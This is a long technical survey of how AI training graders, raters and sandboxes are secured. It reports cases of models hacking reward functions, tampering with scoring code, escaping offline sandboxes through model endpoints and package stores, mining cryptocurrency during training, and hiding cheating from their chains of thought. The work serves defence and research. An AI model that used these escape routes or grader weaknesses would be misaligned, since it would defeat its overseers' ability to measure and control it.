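InstructGPT wrote text and had no tools. Contractors read some of its answers on a web page and the reward model scored others, but neither carried out instructions in the answers. An answer could mislead a contractor or get too high a score from the reward model, but it could not open the database or change a stored score as long as the web page displayed it as text and never ran it as code.

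A text-only model was in a similar position to OpenSSH's unprivileged worker, except that it could send only one kind of message. To affect anything beyond that message, even a very capable model would have had to influence someone's judgement or exploit a software bug, and it had only one turn per prompt to try.

The arrangement gave no protection against bad judgements. When contractors approved confident errors, their approvals trained the reward model to score similar errors highly, and it then scored thousands of answers that no person checked.

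### Models as judges

Collecting comparisons from people is slow and expensive, so labs began to collect them from language models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this to make a model less harmful. A language model read a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and chose the answer that better fitted the principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices, together with human comparisons of how helpful answers were. People still wrote the principles but no longer judged each pair of answers for harm.

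Labs can also have a language model grade each run directly instead of using a reward model. This judge typically receives the task, the grading instructions and the agent's output, and in some set-ups also a reference answer or the transcript of the run.

In direct grading, the judge may follow text in the agent's output that looks like an instruction. This weakness, known as *prompt injection*, did not affect InstructGPT's reward model. The harm is limited to a wrong score if the judge can only return a number, but a judge with a shell or a password could be steered into changing other parts of the system. The principle of least privilege therefore applies to judges as much as to agents.

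The judge's comments also need protection, because a judge that has read a reference answer may reveal part of it when explaining a grade to the agent. Engineers can keep the explanation for reviewers and send only the score back to training.

### When raters open what an agent made

Agents submit spreadsheets, websites and working programs. A rater can't tell whether a program works just by reading a description of it, and opening it means running code that an agent wrote. A similar problem arises with automatic graders that execute code, but a human rater may run the code on a computer that is signed in to the rating tool.

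A rater's sign-in to the rating tool is a credential, so a program that could use it might record judgements in the rater's name or read other tasks. It would not need to attack the database, because the tool would accept its requests as coming from an authorised person. An agent could also do such things unintentionally. For example, a careless program that searches a computer for files could copy confidential grading instructions into its own output.

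A linked web page can change after the rater has looked at it. The stored judgement would then refer to content that no longer exists, and a later reviewer could not check it. Whoever runs the page can also see that somebody has opened the link.

A safer design, based on privilege separation, would open the agent's files on a temporary remote machine that sends the rater only a picture of the screen and passes back mouse clicks and typing. The rater would enter the judgement on a separate page that the remote machine cannot reach, and the system would save a fixed copy of everything the rater saw. This would slow raters down and make some work harder to judge, such as a program that needs a microphone or a particular phone. A program that looks right during a short demonstration and fails later could also still fool the rater, as the robot hand did.

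It is not publicly known whether labs work this way. Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of OpenAI's rating page, but those show a tool for judging text. Public accounts do not establish whether raters open agents' files on their own computers, who can change a stored judgement, or whether an audit log records the change. There is also little public information about how a lab would find and remove bad judgements after a reward model had trained on them.

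### Data contractors

Labs often recruit raters through outside firms, which hold some of the grading infrastructure. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises a *Business Insider* investigation of one such firm, Scale AI, which had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential manuals on how contractors should deal with weaknesses in Google's chatbot Bard. Other files listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "low quality" and "cheating".

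The security failure was in a sharing setting, which exposed confidential files and let anyone with the link edit some of them. An altered manual could change the judgements of every rater who followed it, even if the rating page, database and reward model all worked correctly. Ticong reports no such alteration. Scale AI said it had disabled public sharing and was investigating.

Mercor, another firm that supplies expert raters and training data, suffered a more serious breach in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from computers that installed it. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected and hired outside investigators.

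The amount of data the attackers took is less certain. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks down the data, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims. It also reports that the breach may have exposed clients' data-labelling rules and training strategies. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

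A spokesman confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. In *USA*, an extract from the newspaper's report, Bindley (2026) counts at least seven class-action lawsuits in the weeks after the breach. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes what it calls the suits' "speculative claims". If the screenshots exist and were taken during rating sessions, they could show clients' unreleased outputs and grading instructions, even if the attackers never entered a client's network.

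OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects with Mercor running, according to The Next Web. By July, Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. None of these accounts describes altered judgements. But stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder change data as well as read it. To rule out tampering, a lab would need to compare its copies of the judgements with records that the intruder could not have changed.

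Rater data can also be unreliable without an intruder. According to Futurism, the magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about a Scale AI programme for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors who were supposed to be experts filled the programme with what the documents call "spam", including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Scale AI still paid many of them. A lab that thinks it is buying human judgement may therefore be training on the output of another company's model, without any of the controls it would apply to its own AI judge.

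### Users as raters

Companies can also collect judgements from the people who use their products. These judgements are plentiful and concern real tasks, but the company does not choose or train the people who make them. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75%, but anyone using ChatGPT can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

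In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

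An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 40%, the honest answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so the flattering answer wins. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

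OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account more cautiously says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. Both explanations come from the company itself, and neither includes an experiment that retrains the model without the user feedback, so how much the feedback contributed remains unclear.

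OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like it. The trial was a poor check on this change because such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and a model that had learned to earn approving clicks would tend to do well.

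OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Access controls could not have prevented the failure, because there was no break-in and all the feedback came from users entitled to give it. A separate test for sycophancy might have prevented it.

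Cursor, the code-editor company, uses a more direct signal. In 2025 it described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects earns $-0.25$, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The rule discourages annoying suggestions, but a user may accept code that is wrong, and the reward stays the same if a bug appears a week later.

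Tab can influence this signal only through what it suggests. Cursor's Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, had more ways to affect its own feedback. It avoided penalties by making broken tool calls, because its own output determined which examples the pipeline kept. It did not need to fool a user or reach the stored data to do this.

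## Graders that run code and the sandboxes around them, 2021 to 2026

For coding tasks, companies can check whether a model's program works by running it instead of asking a rater. They usually use *unit tests*, which call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are fast and cheap, and flattery does not affect their results, but they require a company to run code it does not trust.

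OpenAI built a sandbox to test Codex, a language model trained on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that the sandbox was needed because generated programs are often wrong and some public code is malicious. It was meant to stop programs from changing the host machine, staying on it after a test, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. Firewall rules blocked every connection that the experiment did not need.

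Codex only wrote the program, whereas an agent works inside the sandbox, where it can explore, read an error message and try something else. The sandbox therefore has to keep the agent's files and running programs in place between steps. On DeepSeek's platform, according to Huang and colleagues, half of the containers last more than 17 minutes and 1% last more than three hours. One group of about 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 open at once.

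Sandboxes are idle for most of that time. In the Amazon training runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, they were waiting for the model's next action for 74 to 91% of their lifetimes. Operators save money by packing many sandboxes onto each machine, and some also reuse sandboxes. Both practices make runs share more, so agents can reach more.

Tests can also be wrong. Before training, Amazon checks that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed on two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, so an agent could have earned full marks on them by doing nothing. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes a longer review in which one agent runs the reference solution and a separate language model looks for ways to pass the tests without achieving the task's aim. Such checks make grading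 more accurate, but they do not prevent an agent from accessing the grader.

### Grading in the agent's own container

In the simplest design, the grader runs its tests in the agent's container after the agent stops. The operator doesn't have to pay for a second container or copy anything. This design also works best for some tasks, such as repairing a running database, where the result is the state of the machine and a list of file changes would not capture it.

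The agent may have had full control of the container. It could have replaced a program that the tests depend on, changed the system settings or left a process running in the background. It could also have read any tests or answers stored there, including later versions of the code in the project's history.

LEGO-RL, the Huawei framework, grades in this way. Du and colleagues protect the container with several measures:

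- The grading software sits in folders that the agent can read but not change.
- The framework hides the project's history while the agent works and restores it if the tests need it.
- A helper container with higher privileges controls network access, so the agent cannot loosen the limits.
- The task's disk image includes everything the tests require, so a verdict does not depend on a download.

Du and colleagues had seen agents take shortcuts that exposed grading information. They had also seen broken environments give rewards unrelated to the agent's work. Their measures block known shortcuts. Setup and grading take up little of the time in an average run, although a few runs take much longer.

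DeepSeek's typical sandbox also goes through setup, tool calls and then tests. Huang and colleagues report that agents on the platform that runs it have attacked the software around them. Agents sent forged requests to the program that carries out commands inside the sandbox. When DeepSeek restricted access to files and to that program, one agent's attempt to bypass the restrictions corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. The restrictions apply even to processes with full administrator rights, which is essential if the grader must share a container with the agent.

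### Grading in a fresh container

Amazon's separate grading sandbox is a new container that receives only the agent's patch. The agent cannot read anything in it during the run, and its other changes to the old container do not affect the grade.

This requires about two sandboxes per grading. One validation run with 640 gradings created 1,281 sandboxes. In three training runs that created grading containers on demand, the median wait for a container averaged 6.2 seconds. Keeping spare containers running cut that to 0.12 seconds, but the sandboxes then reserved 2.46 times as much processor time. Yan and colleagues found no clear evidence that the spare containers made training faster once it was under way. In another experiment, the pool of spare containers was too small, and half of the gradings had to wait for a new one, typically for 39 seconds.

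Yan and colleagues estimate that all sandboxes, including those in which agents work, cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. A lab would therefore save little by returning to a shared container for ordinary coding tasks.

Reusing a grading container weakens the separation between submissions, because one submission can leave behind changes that affect the next. The usual commands for resetting a code project do not restore the rest of the machine. Amazon's software compares the container's packages, folders, settings and processes with a record made when the container started, and deletes the container if it cannot restore them. This check covers only the recorded items. On one collection of tasks, almost a quarter of the checks ended with a new container. The software also reuses each container at most eight times, and Amazon leaves reuse off by default.

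Copying a patch can also cause honest work to fail. In 165 of the 640 gradings in the validation run, the grader had to undo edits that came with the disk image before it could apply the agent's patch. Otherwise, those submissions would have scored zero regardless of quality.

### Grading on a remote service

A remote grader runs on different machines from the agent, receives a submission and returns a score. The agent can write the submission and read whatever comes back, but it cannot access the grader's files unless the service has a security flaw.

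According to its documentation, OpenAI limits customer-written Python graders to 256 kilobytes of code, two minutes of running time, two processor cores, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, with no network access. If the grader crashes or returns something other than a valid number, OpenAI records a score of 0. This prevents a crash from producing a pass, but good work can wrongly receive a 0 when the grader fails.

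These graders faced a fairly weak threat. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* notes that the training service handled only single replies, without interaction with an environment, so the models could submit misleading text but could not explore a machine. The limits mostly protect OpenAI from faulty or malicious customer code.

DeepSeek uses a similar service for short programming problems. It sends the code to containers that are already running, which avoids the start-up delay, and then cleans up on a best-effort basis. Huang and colleagues rate this as the weakest isolation of their four sandbox types. GPU code costs more to grade because it needs a GPU, so DeepSeek compiles it on CPUs first and divides each GPU into isolated parts.

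Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect's graders run in the main evaluation process, outside the agent's sandbox container, and can send commands into the container. This keeps the grader's code and reference answers away from the agent. But if a grader runs a test inside the container, it relies on files and programs that the agent may have changed. The agent can then tamper with the evidence for the score, even though it cannot change the score directly.

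Output from the sandbox can also cause problems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warns that agents might one day use injection attacks from inside the sandbox against Inspect's own code. A more ordinary problem is that Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output by default and give no error when they drop the rest, so a grader may read an incomplete result.

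A remote grader does not have to delay training much. ROLL, Alibaba's training framework, assigns text generation, environments, rewards and weight updates to separate groups of workers, so one run can be scored while others continue. However, the operator has to keep another service available.

### Grading by a model that reads the transcript

A model judge does not need to run the agent's code, so it needs no sandbox unless it has its own tools. Its cost depends on how much it reads and writes. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), reading a 100,000-token transcript costs 10 cents, or 1,000 dollars for 10,000 runs. The judge's written reasoning adds to the cost, and a long transcript can be slow to read.

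The agent cannot see the judge's instructions unless someone exposes them, but it writes much of the transcript that the judge reads, including its messages, its commands and any text that its programs print. In its own service, OpenAI limits the damage by forcing the judge's score into a fixed range and treating anything that is not a number as 0, but this does not prevent an undeserved high score. OpenAI suggests comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts, since a model that has learned to exploit the judge will get high scores from the judge and low scores from the experts.

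Transcripts contain information that tests lack. DeepSeek's agents sometimes downloaded a newer release of a software package because it already contained the feature they were supposed to write. The resulting code could pass every test, but a judge that reads the transcript may notice the download. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking only the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

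Judges are therefore safer as an addition to tests than as a replacement. If a judge can reject a run but cannot raise its score, an agent that fools it gains no more than the tests already gave. Alibaba's process for selecting training examples follows this pattern, since an example must pass every stage it goes through. Simple rules remove malformed tool calls, a judge checks whether the solution addresses the problem, a sandbox runs the tests, and human experts inspect a sample.

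### What a sandbox shares with its host

The separation between an agent and a grader also depends on the type of sandbox. The types differ mainly in how they use the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions.

A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that Linux restricts by hiding other processes, files and networks from them and limiting their memory and processor time. The processes still send their requests to the host's kernel. A *user-space kernel*, such as gVisor, which OpenAI used for Codex, is a program that handles many of those requests in place of the host's kernel. A *micro virtual machine*, or microVM, has its own kernel, which the processor's hardware features isolate from the host.

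| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What code must defeat to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | The kernel's protections or the container's settings |
| User-space kernel | The hardware and, for a smaller set of requests, the kernel | Usually the user-space kernel and then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The hardware, the virtualisation software and a few simulated devices | The virtualisation software or a simulated device |
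| Full virtual machine | The same, usually with more simulated devices | The same, usually with more code to attack |

On July 1, 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, gave a talk that favoured microVMs. According to The Stack, he argued that an agent could take over a microVM's kernel and still not control the physical machine. He said that escape would take a much harder chain of attacks, not that it was impossible.

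MicroVMs take up more of a machine than containers do. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single machine, a ratio of four to one, though Huang and colleagues describe these as working levels, not limits. To save memory, DeepSeek lets microVMs on the same machine share one copy of their read-only system files. This cut peak memory use by 40% in a test, but it also means the microVMs share slightly more than the table suggests.

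Virtual machines can start quickly. In Amazon's comparison, an open-source system called CubeSandbox restored small microVMs from saved snapshots in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.2 seconds to create a larger container. But in a burst of 10,000 requests, CubeSandbox delivered 7,740 working sandboxes and Sandman delivered all 10,000. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they had tuned their own system more. Anyscale, which sells software for running programs across many machines, reports starting 100,000 sandboxes in 20 seconds with gVisor, a user-space kernel.

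Amazon nevertheless uses ordinary containers. On its cloud, running every sandbox in a microVM would require either whole physical servers or virtual machines inside virtual machines. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Amazon uses to block network traffic, so switching to it might have improved kernel isolation but weakened network blocking. Agents' code runs with administrator rights inside containers that share a kernel with other jobs, and Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious job on the same kernel.

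Several organisations run containers inside virtual machines as a compromise. DeepSeek does this so that code escaping from a container does not directly reach the physical machine, although it may still reach other containers in the same virtual machine. UK AISI puts a hardened virtual machine around each container in SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out. OpenAI's research containers also ran inside a parent virtual machine, but public accounts do not make clear whether it was one of the microVMs in Bhardwaj's talk.

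Some evaluation tools, including Inspect and an evaluator from NVIDIA, also offer a mode with no isolation. The NVIDIA evaluator's documentation recommends this mode only for development and testing.

### Limits on the network

UK AISI's sandboxing guide classifies isolation by which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects its host, and what the agent can reach over the network. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a microVM with open internet access protects the host well, but the agent can still look up any published answer.

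Network limits usually follow Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe rule, under which the system refuses a connection unless a list allows it. DeepSeek's training framework sets permissions for each task, and a filter outside the agent's control checks the address, port and protocol of the agent's traffic. The permissions can change between stages, for example if a task needs downloads during setup but not afterwards. Amazon installs its rules before the agent starts and prevents the agent's container from changing them. The rules also block a cloud service that gives machines information about themselves, which can include credentials. Installing the full set of rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

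A setting that appears to block the network may have no effect. When Amazon's engineers tested six containers with a label that denied outbound access, all six reached the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the blocking rule. Sandman now rejects the label if it cannot enforce the rule. Before each grading, it also checks from inside the container whether the actual network limit matches the declared one.

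Inspect has a similar problem. The Docker configuration it generates turns off networking, but a developer's own configuration replaces it completely. Docker allows internet access by default, so the developer has to repeat the restriction. In its documentation for Hawk, a system for running evaluations, METR warns that sandbox providers enforce different rules and advises users to verify the isolation themselves. Hawk will not run a task that requests internet access unless the wider set of evaluations allows it.

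### Package stores and caches

Agents often need software packages, so cutting off all network access can make tasks impossible. Before July 2026, OpenAI's container service tried to provide access without opening the whole internet. OpenAI gave each run its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, and controlled the network separately from the container. Some workloads had no internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or package installation.

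The containers fetched packages from internal copies of public registries, including one that ran on JFrog's Artifactory software. Some workloads could also request web pages through a cache whose rules were set centrally. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and track what each model did online. This setup also made package installation more reliable, since jobs did not depend on public sites.

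Stores and caches of this kind are part of the boundary because they can reach places that the sandbox cannot. An agent that takes control of one may gain the same access, as agents did when they broke out through OpenAI's package store in July 2026. Stronger containers do not prevent this, because the sandbox has to allow traffic to the store.

A shared store also connects runs to one another, because an agent's downloads can leave traces there that another agent may be able to see. Redwood Research reports that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate noticed one another in this way. This is an example of Lampson's storage channels.

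A package service can give away answers even if it has no security flaws. DeepSeek's agents scanned for reachable package services and used one to fetch publicly hosted source code. The service worked as designed, but the material it was permitted to provide included solutions. Engineers can address this by limiting each task to particular packages and versions, which is more a decision about content than about security.

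Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, argued to The Stack that agents did not need a caching proxy. He suggested that people or other agents receive package requests and place the packages in a read-only location. This would remove the agent's live connection to the outside, but it could slow open-ended work. DeepSeek used more than 100,000 different container workspaces in one week, so a person could not realistically approve each download. For tasks with predictable needs, engineers can include the packages in the disk image, as Du and colleagues do for tests.

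### Model endpoints and the Prime Intellect case

A *harness* is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. It often runs inside the sandbox, so even an "offline" sandbox may need a connection to a *model endpoint*, the service that runs the model. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, published in August 2026, describes how that connection undid the sandbox's network limits.

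Prime Intellect, which develops open tools for training models, was preparing an experiment on monitors that watch agents while they work. It put a code word in a file in a public code repository, gave agents an earlier copy without the word, and turned off web access. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3 and expected them all to fail, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the correct word.

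The sandbox blocked the outside websites that the agent tried, but it allowed requests to the model endpoint, which could retrieve web content. The agent used the endpoint to find the repository and read the word, which was the answer to the task. The endpoint accepted the requests because they were valid and used a normal function of the service. The agent therefore got around the limit on web access and received a false pass.

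This was a single success on a task with no honest solution, so it does not show how often models do this in ordinary tests. Prime Intellect found no sign that the agents had gone beyond public material. But the weakness came from a common arrangement of sandbox and endpoint, which other agents could also use. The company's wider review found model-serving programs that a malicious user might have used to reach other systems.

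Prime Intellect changed its verifiers library, which developers use to build training environments, so that the sandbox's limits also apply to whatever the endpoint retrieves. Meridian Labs made similar changes to Inspect, and some developers of model-serving software turned off remote retrieval by default. UK AISI now states in its documentation that turning off a container's network does not restrict the model provider, the evaluation process or tools that run outside the sandbox.

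Amazon runs its harness outside its sandboxes, so they don't need a path to the model and can block all outgoing traffic except replies and connections within the container. Other developers keep the harness in the sandbox to make training more like real use. Alibaba sends the harness's requests through a proxy to avoid a mismatch between training and use, which can make an agent perform much worse.

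### The ROME training incident

*Let It Flow* also describes agents that got past the intended limits during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the servers that trained ROME, including attempts to reach internal systems and activity that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred across several runs, engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs contained the calls that had started the traffic.

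In the most serious case, an agent opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote access to an Alibaba Cloud machine. The team also found that agents had used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt. The sandbox's limit on outbound access failed, and the agents gained computing capacity and a route out of the training network. The consequences included higher costs, less computing power for training, and legal and reputational risk. There is no report that the agents reached a grader.

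The matching records are good evidence that the agents caused the traffic. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of RL, meaning that it arose as a means to some other goal. But mining has no obvious use in the assigned tasks, and the records alone are not enough to confirm the team's explanation of why the agents did it.

It is also unclear which control failed. ROCK, Alibaba's sandbox system, includes a proxy that governs each sandbox's outbound traffic. The agents may have got past it, or it may have been missing or misconfigured in those runs. Other engineers therefore have no specific fault to look for, unlike in the Prime Intellect case. The incident is still a reason to have an alarm outside the training system, because the team learned of the problem from the cloud firewall and not from its training measurements.

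### How public descriptions compare

Public accounts usually contain more detail about sandboxes than about graders:

| Component | Where it runs | What separates it from the agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex test sandbox, 2021 | Containers on OpenAI's cloud infrastructure | gVisor and a firewall around the code; the model has no access while the tests run | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* |
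| OpenAI's research containers, before July 2026 | One container per run, with a parent virtual machine | The agent works inside; the grader's location is not public | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's customer-written graders | OpenAI's servers | A separate service with no network access | OpenAI |
| Inspect's graders | The evaluation process, outside the sandbox | The sandbox boundary, except for tests that run inside it | UK AISI |
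| Amazon's test runner | A fresh container on the training cluster | A separate container, an access token and network rules, but possibly a shared kernel | Yan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's tests | Typically the agent's sandbox, away from the GPU servers | Limits on files and internal connections | Huang and colleagues |
| LEGO-RL's tests | The agent's container | Read-only tools, hidden project history and a separate network controller | Du and colleagues |
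| Alibaba's reward workers | A separate group of workers in ROLL | A split between reward workers and the sandboxes that ROCK manages | *Let It Flow* |
| Prime Intellect's agent environments | Docker containers or the company's own sandboxes | The agent works inside; a server forwards its model requests | Prime Intellect |
| Sandboxes for the Kimi models | Kubernetes for K2, Firecracker microVMs for K3 | The agent works inside; only the sandbox technology is known | Yan and colleagues |

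Open training frameworks often leave the grader's security to whoever builds the task, so choosing a framework does not by itself determine what an agent can read or change. LEGO-RL trains with verl, an open RL framework, and adds its own sandbox protections. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* presents prime-rl as a training framework that supports environments from the verifiers library.

Du and colleagues compared their training framework, LEGO-RL, with ten others. They found partial defences against reward hacking in two, slime and Alibaba's system, and no reported defences in the other eight, including verl. The comparison favours their own framework, and the eight may have defences that were not reported. Still, a team that adopts one of these frameworks should test whether its agents can reach the grader before relying on the scores.

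## Experiments on models that tamper with their graders, 2024 to 2026

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would alter the code that computed their own reward, and found that they sometimes did. Everitt and Hutter had already modelled such tampering in a grid world, and the new experiments let researchers count cases of it in language models. Later experiments examined how often models cheat on ordinary evaluation tasks, what else they learn from cheating, and whether their behaviour depends on what they believe a grader rewards.

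### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

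On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder than the tasks with hidden graders, and METR ran them with different software around the model, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the grader.

METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. The submission returned a correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. It also kept the program from measuring the real running time, so the code appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast. The submission could reach the stored answer because it ran in the same process as the scoring program. On another task, o3 replaced part of the scoring software so that every answer passed.

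o3 often recognised that users would not want this. After one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each wording. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to hack. So did 14 of 20 runs in which the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR concedes that this scenario was contrived and that o3 may have seen through it.

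A reminder did stop Ghosh's Claude models from breaking a rule, but they seem to have been careless, whereas o3 was planning to cheat.

People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

METR's counts are probably too low. It looked for hacks by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. On a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, the transcript check found four hacks and the score check found three, two of which were among those four. If the methods missed hacks independently, the estimated total would be $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five found. Both methods are likely to miss subtle hacks, so even that estimate could be low, and the sample is tiny.

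It is also unclear whether attempts that could not have succeeded should count as reward hacking. On one task, o3 often tried to read stored answers that were not there. METR counted these attempts because o3 could have learned the habit in training.

### What else models learn from cheating

METR tested finished models, which receive no reward for their scores in an evaluation, and inferred that they had learned to cheat in training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking during training, using coding environments from the company's production training. The bad behaviour spread beyond the coding tasks and included sabotage of detection code. Such sabotage is especially damaging to grading infrastructure because a weakened detector could miss cheating in the training of later models.

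Anthropic's 2026 experiment with 80 hackable environments produced a model willing to tamper with its own reward. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulation and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers, who call the model a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current run.

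Both studies found that cheating can spread, but their results on sabotage differ. They trained different models, and it is unclear which difference between them explains this. The narrower result is only partly reassuring for a security engineer, because a model that pursues reward in the current run gains little from weakening a detector for its successors but could gain a lot from attacking its current grader.

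*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a contrasting result from an RL run that formed part of o3's training, before any safety training. The researchers gave the model some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful reward hacking had stayed very rare during this part of training, so the model may have had little to generalise from. That explanation fits Anthropic's findings and suggests that the amount of successful cheating matters, though none of these studies reports a threshold.

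### Cheating in security evaluations

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers newer models and a different kind of task. In each task, the model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The rules limit what the model may attack, and UK AISI counts any step outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone.

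All five models that UK AISI tested in cybersecurity evaluations, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are minimums, because UK AISI used a language model to detect attempts and knows that this method misses some. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems other than the target or probed the evaluation software for the flag.

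The more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI takes this as a sign that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. That conclusion rests on only five models, but it is good news if true, because developers control training.

In one evaluation, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The outer boundary held, a security alert went off, and no information leaked. The model reached nothing of value, but UK AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. UK AISI has since tightened its security further.

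Asking the models about their cheating did not reliably reveal it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the steps that broke the rules. In other runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action.

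METR got more encouraging results from chains of thought in 2025. It gave OpenAI a classifier to run on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, and the flagged reasoning that METR then reviewed did concern reward hacking. The two findings can both be true, because a mention of cheating in a chain of thought is useful evidence even though the absence of one proves little.

Cheating can also spoil an evaluation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model on one of its standard set-ups. The model used its intermediate submissions, which the evaluation needed in order to work, to extract information about a hidden test suite. According to UK AISI, this seriously damaged METR's results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation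 (CAISI) also found agents using their tools to cheat, and built software to search its old transcripts for more cases.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

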